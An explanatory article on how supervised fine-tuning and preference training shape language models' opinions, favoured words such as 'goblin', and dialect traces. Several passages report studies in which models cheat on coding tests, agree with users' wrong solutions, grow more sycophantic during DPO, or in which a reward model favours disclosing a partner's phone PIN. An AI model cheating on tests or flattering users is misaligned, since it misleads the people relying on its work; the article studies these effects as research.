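Models kept much of their original opinion even after DPO reversed it. Liu and colleagues took models that SFT had made Republican and DPO had then made Democratic. They halved the change that DPO had made to the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. On average, 94% of the Democratic answers on covered questions switched back to Republican. When a second round of SFT had reversed the opinions instead, halving its change switched back only 38%. For reversals from Democratic to Republican,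 the figures were 59% for DPO and 39% for SFT.

A finished model's opinions are therefore only partial evidence about the annotators who shaped them. Two models can give the same survey answers even if one learned its opinion from demonstrations and the other was trained on opposite demonstrations, then on a strong set of comparisons that reversed their effect.

### DPO on one value at a time

A more direct way to isolate the second stage is to keep opinions out of the first. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) drew 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models and had a language model remove every example relevant to any of them from the Tülu 3 SFT data. They used the remaining 19,748 examples to teach four OLMo and Qwen base models to follow instructions.

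For each of 49 values, they then used DPO to train a separate copy of each model on 4,000 pairs in which one answer clearly fitted the value better. They selected these pairs from six existing preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, whose typical pairs Bhatia and colleagues had found to contain little disagreement. The other 17 values had too few suitable pairs.

The researchers gave the models scenarios in which acting on one value conflicted with acting on another, and measured how often the models acted on each. They report that the training consistently moved the models towards the intended value. Since they had tried to remove the values from the SFT data, most of that movement should come from DPO. This result and the one from the synthetic pairs support the value-gap explanation, which is that common datasets contain pairs that can teach values, but the signal is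 weak when those pairs are mixed with many that differ only in style.

It is also hard to infer an annotator's opinions from a model's. In the study, training on one value changed how the models acted on others, and the similarity between two values' written descriptions hardly predicted which ones would change (a correlation of 0.05). A model could therefore pick up a value its annotators never favoured as a side effect of training on one they did favour.

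### From survey answers to annotators

Preference training had a weak effect in the first experiments because of the common datasets they used. Comparisons can overturn what SFT taught when the two answers disagree and one side wins consistently. Even raters with strong shared politics would leave little trace if developers showed them only pairs of answers that agree about politics.

None of these experiments recruited annotators and measured whether a model picked up their opinions. GPT-3.5 wrote WildChat's answers, and another OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's. In the experiments with mixtures, a group's most common survey answer represented everyone in it, including members who disagreed. The training data in those experiments also showed people choosing numbered options, whereas annotators who write demonstrations decide whether to express an opinion at all. Many would avoid it, particularly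 if told to be neutral.

Model-written data can also carry opinions that readers would not notice. Liu and colleagues had their opinionated Llama models answer 5,000 questions from each of three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models shifted slightly towards the opinions of the models that wrote their training data. Llama models with opposing opinions differed by about 63 points in their agreement with the two groups, and the smaller models trained on their answers differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points on average. A developer who removed every political example from such data could still pass on slight political leanings to a new model.

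## OpenAI's account of a rewarded word, "goblin"

Researchers outside the large AI companies rarely see the training data behind a commercial model's habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) reports the only known case in which a developer traced a favoured word through its own training records. OpenAI concludes that a reward meant to encourage a playful personality made its models mention goblins, and that these mentions then appeared in the demonstrations used to train later models.

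ChatGPT mostly used "goblin" in metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) gives examples from users, including one that calls ovens "filthy little goblins". OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1 and users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. Staff were checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both words. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, though OpenAI gives no absolute rates. OpenAI did not find the increase alarming at the time, but it investigated again when the words became much more common with GPT-5.4.

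### The "Nerdy" personality

ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which placed instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation. The "Nerdy" instructions were to act as a playful and wise mentor who undercuts pretension through playful language. This personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". It used the word about 78 times as often per response as all the other personalities combined.

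PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives figures from OpenAI's chart of how mentions changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

| Personality | Change in mentions of "goblin" |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient and Professional | Fell |

OpenAI argues that the word would have spread more evenly if the models had just picked it up from an internet trend. The concentration alone is weak evidence about training, because the prompt asks for playful language and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. But if the prompt and its users stayed much the same from one model to the next, neither explains a 40-fold increase.

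### What the rewards favoured

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out from the others, scoring the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

Comparing answers to the same task helps prevent a few questions about folklore from distorting the result. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but a figure of 76.2% requires at least 21, with 16 favouring the creature words. If each dataset were independent and equally likely to favour or disfavour those words, at least 16 of 21 would favour them only about 1% of the time. OpenAI also doesn't report how much the scores differed, which determines how strongly training would push the model towards the word.

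The result is only a correlation. Answers with goblins may also have been funnier or more vivid, and may have scored higher for that reason. A sharper test would replace the goblin with another image, leave the rest of the answer unchanged and score it again, but OpenAI doesn't report one. Peng and colleagues tested reward models in a similar way by reordering "not X, but Y".

A reward can make a word more common even if nobody meant to teach it, because reinforcement learning raises the probability of whole answers, including any incidental words. Suppose 2% of playful answers mention a goblin, compared with 0.1% of plain ones, and a reward for playfulness alone raises the playful share from 20% to 80%. The share of all answers that mention a goblin would then more than triple, from 0.48% to 1.62%.

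In this example, goblins appear in 2% of playful answers, so rewarding playfulness alone could raise mentions to at most 2%, about a fourfold increase. A 40-fold increase would require either a much closer link between goblins and playfulness or a reward that favours goblins among equally playful answers. OpenAI's description fits the second possibility, since the company writes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures".

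### How the habit spread to other conversations

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins also became more common elsewhere. To find out why, it tracked the words during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, so OpenAI thinks the habit transferred from answers with the prompt to answers without it. This is possible because the same weights produce the answers for every personality, so training under one prompt can change the answers under the others.

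The figures from ChatGPT's users differ from those OpenAI tracked during training. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose about 40-fold under Nerdy but only 1.6-fold under Default. The user figures compare two finished models, so other stages of training may account for the difference, which OpenAI does not explain. Two rates that rise together could also have a common cause, such as a second reward that favours creature words. Training the same model again without the Nerdy reward would distinguish between these possibilities, but OpenAI doesn't report having done so.

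In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied when a habit learned under one system prompt spreads to others, partly in response to OpenAI's account. They had a language model write answers that always included "goblin", then used SFT on those answers to teach the habit to copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each copy under only one of 15 system prompts. They repeated this with three other behaviours: shorter reasoning, agreement with users' wrong solutions, and cheating on coding tests. In total, they trained 120 models.

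Some copies, including one trained with "You are a helpful assistant," mentioned goblins under almost any prompt, while others did so mainly under their training prompt. Zhao and colleagues could partly predict this difference before training. For each prompt, they averaged the model's internal activity over 10,000 web texts and measured its distance from the average without a system prompt. The greater the distance, the more the behaviour was limited to its training prompt. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

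Zhao and colleagues' experiments support OpenAI's general claim that a habit can spread beyond the prompt under which a model learned it, but they fit the goblin case less well. In tests with a playful training prompt, the goblin habit stayed largely confined to that prompt, where the models mentioned goblins 61.9 percentage points more often than under the other prompts on average. Zhao and colleagues then used ordinary web text to train the model first to answer under the playful prompt as it did without one. This reduced the gap for goblins only to 51.3 points, although it reduced the gap for agreeing with wrong solutions from 26.0 points to 5.6.

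OpenAI's models were much larger and learned the habit from rewards over several rounds of training, so the same prompt could have had a different effect. Zhao and colleagues found that earlier training without a system prompt makes later habits spread more widely. If OpenAI's models had already been trained on ordinary demonstrations that mentioned goblins, a habit later rewarded under the Nerdy personality might have spread more easily.

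### From rewards to demonstrations

The word "goblin" could have entered those demonstrations through the models' own answers, which developers sometimes reuse for SFT, as Meta did for Llama. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that starts with a reward for a playful style. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, so training makes that word more common in the model's answers. When those answers become demonstrations, the model learns the word again through SFT, this time by imitation.

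If a word appears in 0.1% of a model's answers and a reward makes it five times as common, a new model that imitates the rewarded model's answers starts at 0.5%. Applying the same reward again raises the rate to about 2.5%. Without the reward, the rate stops growing, but the new model still uses the word five times as often as the first model originally did.

OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar favourites, but most mentions of frogs turned out to be relevant to the conversation. OpenAI doesn't say how many examples it found or how many came from earlier models' rewarded answers. The loop plausibly explains the words in the data, but the published evidence doesn't document each step.

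### Why GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of "goblin" in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop shows little about the model itself, because the withdrawn setting had been responsible for two-thirds of all mentions. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out training data that contained them.

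These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 was never available with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison. GPT-5.5 may have learned this by imitating earlier models' answers, but the Nerdy reward may also have been used for part of its training. OpenAI does not separate the two effects. It also gives no results from a model trained after both changes, so its account does not show how well they worked.

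OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt telling GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. It suppresses the word "goblin" without changing the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command for removing the instruction.

Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty during training to preserve the model's usual behaviour outside the training prompt. The penalty kept habits learned through SFT from spreading. In reinforcement learning, where they tested it on cheating, it reduced the cheating rate from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. They have not shown that the penalty would have contained a rewarded word at OpenAI's scale.

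### Why finding a word in SFT data doesn't settle its origin

GPT-5.5 learned the word "goblin" from its SFT data, but if OpenAI's account is right, the demonstrations contained the word because of a reward given to an earlier model. An outside researcher who had only the SFT data would have found many goblins and might have concluded that whoever wrote the demonstrations liked the word. A checkpoint saved after SFT could have seemed to confirm this, since the word would have been absent from the base model's answers and present in the checkpoint's.

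The same caution applies to "serendipity". Parikh found the word in OLMo's SFT data, but models wrote most of that data. An SFT checkpoint can show when one model acquired a habit, but not whether the habit began with human-written examples or with scoring by people or programs.

How much this weakens an argument depends on who wrote the demonstrations. The loop needs answers from a model, so it could hardly explain a word found in demonstrations that people wrote unaided. Even OpenAI's early models weren't trained only on demonstrations of that kind. Some of text-davinci-002's were model answers that labelers had rated highly, and ChatGPT's trainers had model-written suggestions.

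The Nerdy reward may not have started the goblin habit. OpenAI allows that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. In *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), the language blogger Ace Linguist searched old conversations and found "gremlin" in an answer from GPT-4o in November 2024, and "goblin" in March 2025. The words seemed to appear in casual conversation, and the blogger suggests that they came from Tumblr and Reddit, where people call themselves goblins and gremlins. One person's chats can't establish where the words came from, but a reward can only make a word more common if the model already uses it at least occasionally.

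### Missing raters and outside checks

Before OpenAI explained the goblins, several people guessed that human raters were responsible. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who suspected that a couple of raters "must have been really into it" and that training had exaggerated their feedback. Amanda Askell of Anthropic hoped that the labelers simply loved goblins. After OpenAI published its account, a commenter below the post said Alexander was right. Mother Jones also described the reinforcement learning as a response to high rankings from human evaluators.

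OpenAI says that it designed a reward for the Nerdy personality, but it doesn't explain how the reward worked or mention human raters. The scores could have come from a reward model trained on people's comparisons, or from a language model that graded answers against a written description of the personality. If a language model did the grading, the preference for goblins might have come from that model or from the description, which OpenAI's staff presumably wrote. OpenAI's account therefore shows how a reward can spread a word, but it isn't evidence that annotators left their mark on the model.

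No outside group appears to have checked OpenAI's explanation against its training data. Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, provided some independent evidence that the habit existed. It posted a chart of creature words in its own traffic and confirmed that GPT models had come to use them more. Later researchers have tended to accept OpenAI's explanation. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026), a paper on auditing language models, uses "goblin fixation" as a harmless test case and cites OpenAI for the claim that it came from personality training.

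Simple tests can miss the habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports ten answers from each of five GPT models to several short prompts. Asked for a creature whose name starts with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, while the older GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" half the time. The post took such results as evidence against human feedback as the cause. But OpenAI had found the word in metaphors, and a model can use goblins in playful metaphors without naming one when asked for a creature.

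OpenAI could at least search its records for a particular word. As *The goblins are the paperclips* points out, people noticed this effect because it showed up as a single noun, and most side effects of a reward will be harder to spot. A gradual shift towards formal English, for example, would change many ordinary words slightly, and an audit that compared answers with and without a single word could easily miss it.

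## Why imitation is the simpler explanation for dialect traces

A dialect consists largely of small differences in ordinary words. Nigerian and American writers share nearly all their vocabulary, but they differ in how often they write "it's" for "it is" and in whether they spell "colour" with a "u". If a model shares these habits with its annotators, it could have learned them from the examples they wrote or from the answers they ranked, but the first explanation requires fewer assumptions.

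### What a writer passes on

SFT raises the probability of every word in a demonstration. A 200-word answer contains 200 of the writer's word choices, and the loss weights habitual choices as heavily as deliberate ones. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) makes this argument about mathematics. A demonstration has no score attached to show which details matter, so the model has to learn the irrelevant ones along with the useful ones. A reward for correct answers carries far less information, but over many attempts the details that don't affect correctness cancel out.

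They tested the idea by letting training adjust only 13 numbers in a Qwen model. Reinforcement learning raised its score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, while SFT raised it only to 83%. This fits their hypothesis that SFT uses up a model's capacity on incidental detail. But in reinforcement learning the model practised on its own solutions, which may explain part of the gap. The answers were also checked by a program, which is simpler than a person's judgement.

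A comparison reveals much less about the annotator than a written example does. A choice between two answers gives at most one bit of information. Meta's raters for Llama 2 also marked how much better the winner was on a four-step scale, which allows eight possible responses, or three bits. A complete ranking of nine answers, the most that InstructGPT's contractors gave, could supply about 18 bits. In each case, the information is about how the annotator reacted to text that a model usually wrote. Llama 2's raters did write the prompts, but the preference stage doesn't teach a model to write prompts.

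Comparisons also depend on what the model already writes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes preference optimization as mostly reweighting behaviour already available to the model. The KL penalty restricts it further, and the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most RLHF implementations used this penalty as of 2026. Demonstrations can introduce an expression that the base model rarely used, if enough of them contain it.

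Dialect is especially hard to pass on by ranking because speakers don't notice most of their own habits. An annotator can write "it is" instead of "it's" without thinking about it. For comparisons to teach the same habit, the two answers must differ in it, and the difference must affect the rater's choice, even if the rater only feels that one answer reads better. Llama 2's raters judged helpfulness and safety against written guidelines, and the two answers came from variants of the same chat model, so the raters' choices probably had little to do with contractions.

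For imitation to explain a dialect trace, annotators who speak the dialect must have written a good share of the demonstrations in their usual English. For ranking to explain it, they must have made a good share of the comparisons, the model must already have produced the dialect feature, the paired answers must have differed in it, the raters must have tended to prefer it, and the model must have learned that preference in training. In either case, later training must not have erased the trace.

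### Where the predictions differ

The two explanations lead to different expectations about a finished model and its checkpoints:

| | Learned from demonstrations | Learned from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Many, including ones nobody notices | Fewer, mostly ones that impress a reader |
| First appearance | SFT checkpoint | After the preference stage |
| Frequency | Close to the writers' own | Possibly higher than anyone's |

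The prediction about frequency follows from what each method optimises. SFT trains a model to use dialect features as often as the writers did, whereas rewarding those features sets no such limit. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward itself pushes a model towards a single kind of answer, and that the KL penalty only counteracts this pressure.

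Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, provide some experimental support. They gave models traits such as superstitious optimism, then trained each successive model on its predecessor's answers. Under supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the traits mostly held steady or faded. With enough examples, one trait persisted for at least 20 rounds without growing. In a related test that used free-form documents instead of chat answers, a trait grew by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 runs.

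DPO could strengthen the traits round after round, sometimes to an extreme. In each round, the latest model's answers counted as winners and the original model's as losers. When the researchers restarted every round from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. So ranking can push a habit beyond its original level, but it doesn't always. The experiment also picked winners by a fixed rule, which is more consistent than any group of raters.

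A model trained only by imitation can also use a phrase slightly more often than its writers did. Users and researchers often set a model's temperature below 1, which makes its most likely words even more likely. At 0.7, the setting Chooi used, a model that gives "it is" a probability of 60% and "it's" 40% would write "it is" 64% of the time, so a small excess over the writers' rate is not evidence of ranking.

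### How the cases compare

None of the cases offers a clean test, but each can be set against the predictions:

| Case | Features | First appearance | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delve" in ChatGPT | A conspicuous word, one of many | Unknown | Far above human writing |
| Favoured words in Llama 3.2 | Mostly formal words | Unknown | Above human abstracts |
| Contractions in Llama 2 | Ordinary word pairs | Unknown | Not reported |
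| "Serendipity" in OLMo 3.1 | One conspicuous word | SFT | 14% of answers after SFT, then lower |
| "Not X, but Y" in Mandarin | One construction | Rose at SFT and DPO | Mostly below human writing |
| "Goblin" in GPT-5 models | One conspicuous word | Unknown; rewarded in reinforcement learning | No absolute rates |

The contractions come closest to what imitation predicts, because people write phrases like "it is" and "is not" without thinking, but differences in genre could also explain them. Spelling might have been better evidence, since Nigerian schools generally teach British spelling and a rater is unlikely to prefer an answer because it contains "colour". The ten word pairs that contributed most to Chooi's result on each side include no spelling differences, although a list dominated by very common words would probably miss them.

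"Delve" fits imitation less well than its reputation suggests. In the abstracts ChatGPT wrote, "delves" alone appeared 183 times per million words. In Chooi's Nigerian text, all forms of "delve" accounted for 12.5 word pairs per million. If annotators used the word at that rate, a model that copied them would use it less than a tenth as often as ChatGPT did. Annotators may have used it more in summaries of research than Nigerians do in general writing, which would narrow the gap. Otherwise, something else must have increased the model's use of the word, possibly a preference among raters.

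Llama 3.2 shows the same pattern across many words. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) found 814 words that the assistant used significantly more than its base model did. The assistant also used 813 of them significantly more than scientists did in their abstracts, but those abstracts are a poor guide to how Meta's annotators wrote.

The OLMo and goblin cases provide little evidence about dialect, because nobody has linked either case to human annotators. But they show that a conspicuous word can come from either stage, so a single word is a poor basis for choosing between the explanations.

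### The case for ranking

Comparisons can far outnumber demonstrations. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 and gathered 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration. Meta shifted more annotation effort to ranking after checking 180 examples and finding that the supervised fine-tuned model's answers were "often competitive" with those annotators had written by hand. If annotators' influence depends on the number of judgments they make, they would have far more influence through ranking.

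Meta's comparisons far outnumber its demonstrations, but that advantage shrinks when measured in bits. In the base model that Liu tested, the average uncertainty about the next token was 1.175 nats, or 1.7 bits. At that rate, a 100-token demonstration contains about 170 bits, and 27,540 such demonstrations contain 4.7 million. Meta's comparisons could supply at most 1.4 million bits from the choices alone, or 4.3 million if the four-step scale is included. Much of that is also noise. The helpfulness reward model predicted only 63% of raters' choices on new helpfulness comparisons, where guessing would get 50%.

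These totals don't measure how much of the information is about dialect. Most of a demonstration is about the subject of the prompt, while an annotator could in principle rank answers entirely by style.

*Llama 2* also argues that annotators differ less in how they rank answers than in how they write them. A model trained on demonstrations learns the writers' individual variation, including their worst answers, whereas a model trained on comparisons learns to avoid those answers. This suggests that ranking removes personal quirks. But members of a group share a dialect, so a preference for it could remain when many raters' judgments are combined.

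Raters also don't have to notice a feature for ranking to teach it. Suppose that, other things being equal, they choose an answer with "it is" over one with "it's" 51% of the time. No rater would notice so small a preference, but at a β of 0.1 the formula for the optimum multiplies the odds of "it is" by (0.51/0.49)¹⁰, or about 1.5. A model that had used "it is" half the time would then use it 60% of the time. Telling a 51% preference from an even split takes roughly 20,000 comparisons in which the two answers differ in the feature. Llama 2's data could easily have included that many for something as common as a contraction.

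Base models also have many dialects to reweight, because they learn from internet text by people all over the world. They learn which features occur together, so a preference for one conspicuous feature could bring unnoticed ones with it. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are in a formal Nigerian style that uses "it is" 90% of the time, while the rest use it 50% of the time. If raters have no opinion about contractions but choose the Nigerian style in 60% of comparisons because it sounds educated, then at a β of 0.1 that style grows from 2% to 54% of answers, and the use of "it is" rises from 51% to 72%.

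In this example, ranking produces a broad trace that includes unnoticed features, and the use of "it is" never exceeds 90%, the rate in the Nigerian style itself. Two of the three predictions therefore can't distinguish the explanations, and only the prediction about the stage at which the trace appears still can. The example assumes that the model still produces the Nigerian style often enough after SFT for raters to choose it. If the demonstrations were in American English, SFT might have made that style too rare for raters to see.

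Formality alone is weak evidence of where annotators came from, whether they ranked answers or wrote them. Raters of any nationality might prefer formal English, and the model would then resemble formal Nigerian writing without any Nigerian annotators. People anywhere may also write more formally when paid to write example answers.

### Explanations without annotators

The trace may be a habit that the base model had before anyone wrote demonstrations for it. Parikh found this with many of the one-word answers that models favour. SFT may then make the habit visible by teaching the model to answer questions in a consistent style. If the habit is also common in Nigerian or Indian English, it will look like the work of annotators from those countries.

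Models can also pick up habits from other models. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of models from the French company Mistral that learned from a stronger "teacher" model during SFT. They were trained by logit distillation, in which a student model learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to possible next tokens. This can pass on habits in more detail than finished answers do, because the student also learns how probable the teacher found the words that don't appear in the answer. In the preference stage, the Ministral models generated pairs of answers and a reward model ranked them.

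A trait can also appear at the preference stage without any raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during DPO. The preference data came from models, not from human raters who might enjoy agreement. The increase was larger when training used only pairs that automatically favoured a large model's answer over a small one's, with no human or model comparing the answers, than when it used only pairs judged by GPT-4.1.

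Written instructions can also have a lasting effect on a model's style. For Llama 2, Meta used context distillation, in which the model answered prompts with a safety instruction in front of them and then learned to give the same answers without it. *Llama 2* reports that the resulting answers could overemphasise the instruction and fall back on generic concerns, so Meta kept them only where its safety reward model scored them higher than the originals. An instruction to sound professional could spread formal English in the same way, and so could instructions to human annotators, through the demonstrations they write.

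### What simplicity can justify

An explanation with fewer assumptions can still be less likely. Suppose the conditions for each explanation are independent. If imitation needs two and each has a 30% chance of being true, both hold 9% of the time. If ranking needs five and each has an 80% chance, all five hold 33% of the time. The comparison therefore depends on how plausible the conditions are for a particular model. Imitation of human annotators fails as an explanation for OLMo 3, because models wrote the demonstrations. It is much more plausible for InstructGPT, whose contractors wrote nearly 13,000 of them.

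Juzek and Ward set aside instruction tuning, a form of SFT, because it was not "known to contribute to lexical overrepresentation", and they call human feedback the most plausible cause. But they did not test instruction tuning, and the lack of earlier evidence for its role may only mean that nobody had looked.

It is practical to test imitation first because it is easy to disprove. A developer who has kept the demonstrations can count how often the habit appears in them and compare that with the base model's answers to the same prompts. If the annotators used the habit no more than the base model did, the trained model didn't learn it by copying them. Testing ranking takes more work because the developer must find pairs of answers that differ in little besides the habit, then collect thousands of judgments to detect a slight preference. Even if the habit does turn up in the demonstrations,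 ranking could be a second cause.

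## What only preference comparisons could produce

Checking the demonstrations for a habit can also test whether it came from preference comparisons. If the annotators' own writing lacks the habit, or contains it less often than the model's output does, that points to comparisons.

A word that annotators both write and prefer to read, as some may with "delve", would fail the test even if preference comparisons were the main reason the model uses it. Passing the test doesn't prove that comparisons produced a trait either, because the trait could have come from the base model or machine-written demonstrations.

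Four kinds of trait seem likely to come only from preference comparisons: aversions, qualities that people enjoy reading but rarely write, judgments specific to one group of raters, and behaviour aimed at whoever does the scoring.

### Aversions

A demonstration shows what its writer chose to say, but not what they thought of the alternatives. If it contains no slang, the writer may dislike slang or may not have needed any. A comparison includes a losing answer, so it shows what the annotator liked less. SFT also makes unused expressions rarer, but it gives the model little information about expressions that were already rare. Even if none of InstructGPT's 12,725 demonstrations contained a certain phrase, the true rate at which the contractors used it could still have been as high as one in about 4,200 answers.

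People may also dislike it when a chatbot uses language they use themselves. Suppose annotators use slang in 20% of the answers they write, but choose the answer without slang 60% of the time when they compare two. After SFT, the model would use slang in about 20% of its answers. By the formula for the preference stage, training with a β of 0.1 would reduce that to 0.4%.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for an aversion to African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They compared it with what they call White Mainstream English. They started with RewardBench, a public set of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected answer, and removed the programming questions, leaving 1,843 examples. Software then rewrote the prompts and answers in African American Language, using ten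 rules for grammar and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation. In earlier work, speakers of the variety had rated the respelling 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

All 17 reward models picked the preferred answer less accurately after the translation. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One model favoured a refusal when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but favoured an answer that gave a PIN when the request was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The drop in accuracy alone doesn't show an aversion to the dialect, because both answers were in the same dialect and a general penalty for it would have lowered both scores.

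In a more direct test, each reward model scored the same answer in mainstream English and in African American Language. All 17 scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, even when the prompt was in African American Language. But the result did not hold for human-written text. On 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets with mainstream translations, six models significantly preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred African American Language and two showed no significant preference. The models may therefore have penalized awkward machine-made text, such as "uploat" for "upload", more than the dialect itself. The human-written test isn't decisive either, because tweets without prompts are unlike the answers that reward models normally score.

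Mire and colleagues did not study the raters, and even a clear aversion to the dialect could have come from somewhere else. They suggest that reward models handle the dialect badly partly because preference datasets contain little of it, and that models also learn racial biases from their original training text.

Scores from three of the 17 models, those with "DPO" in their names, hint at these causes. DPO models score an answer by how much the preference stage changed its probability, so any bias the model had before that stage should largely cancel out. These three models still scored the machine-translated dialect 0.48 to 0.62 standard deviations lower than its mainstream equivalent, but they scored the human-written dialect 0.14 to 0.49 higher. These mixed results don't clearly show that preference training taught the models a bias against the dialect.

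Raters, including those who speak the dialect, could plausibly hold such an aversion. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which speakers of African American Language gave a chatbot that used it lower ratings on qualities such as trustworthiness than one that used standard English. But annotators with this view would probably also write their demonstrations in standard English, and the model could then learn to avoid the dialect by imitating those demonstrations.

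Aversions to certain content are easier to find in people's choices than in the examples they write. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven preference datasets. In one, Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower than answers that did not. Someone writing advice would leave the subject out, and a reader could not tell whether the writer objected to it. The raters may not have objected to sustainability either. The dataset's creators had asked a model for answers reflecting diverse values, so some answers may have raised the environment when nobody had asked about it.

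### What people like to read but seldom write

Choosing a long answer takes much less effort than writing one, so people who write short answers, as InstructGPT's contractors mostly did, might still prefer to read fuller ones. OpenAI gave this kind of explanation for ChatGPT's wordiness. Comparisons could also favor agreement and confidence, since a reader may enjoy being told they are right, or like a firm answer where they would have hedged.

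Singhal and colleagues (2023) found that reward models gave longer answers higher scores. Sharma and colleagues (2023) linked preference training to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Zhou and colleagues (2024) reported that reward models penalised expressions of uncertainty.

Movva and colleagues looked for such preferences without deciding in advance what they might be. They represented the difference between the two answers in each pair as a list of numbers, then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks these lists into a small set of recurring features. Each dataset had 32 features, with about four present in a typical pair. They used a language model to describe each feature in words and a regression to estimate how the feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. Together, the features achieved about two-thirds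 of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

These are some of the features related to confidence:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking questions | +7 |
| Reddit | Is definitive and unqualified | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
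| PRISM | Won't give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's circumstances | +1 |

People seem to like confidence when they want advice, but not always when the subject is contested. PRISM's raters disliked both firm opinions and refusals to give one. Training on one of these datasets could therefore make a model more confident, while training on another could make it more cautious. So confidence isn't a general sign of preference training.

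The Reddit data come closest to the test because Reddit's users both wrote the comments and voted on them. A model trained to imitate the comments would be about as definitive as the people who wrote them. Training on the votes could make it more definitive, and even an eight-point advantage could make unqualified answers several times as common if training ran to completion. But the voters and commenters are not necessarily the same people, and the regression shows only a correlation, since definitive comments may also have been better informed.

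Other preferences conflict between datasets. Reddit's voters favoured slang and informal language by 7 points, while raters in HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked informality. On LMArena, where members of the public compare chatbots, a refusal lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, while in HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points.

These conflicts could come from different people or from different circumstances. Someone may enjoy a joke on a forum and dislike it from an assistant. The datasets also give annotators different kinds of answers to compare. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values, but PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, while Community Alignment had one model write four contrasting answers. PRISM's pairs differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer, and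 Community Alignment's differ mostly in content. If all the answers in a dataset share one style, a group's taste in style can have little effect on its choices.

### The same answers, different raters

To isolate the raters' influence, researchers have to give different groups the same answers to judge. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and each person rated five answers on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. One model had written all the answers in response to prompts about gender. To vary the answers, the researchers sometimes told it to reply as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, or to promote equality.

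Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% greater than liberals', and Black participants' odds were 44% greater than White participants'. People within each group also disagreed a good deal.

Ali and colleagues then took equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They treated higher-rated answers as winners and lower-rated ones as losers, and used DPO to train separate copies of seven models on each group's preferences. GPT-4o-mini scored the results:

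| Groups compared | Quality | Difference between their models |
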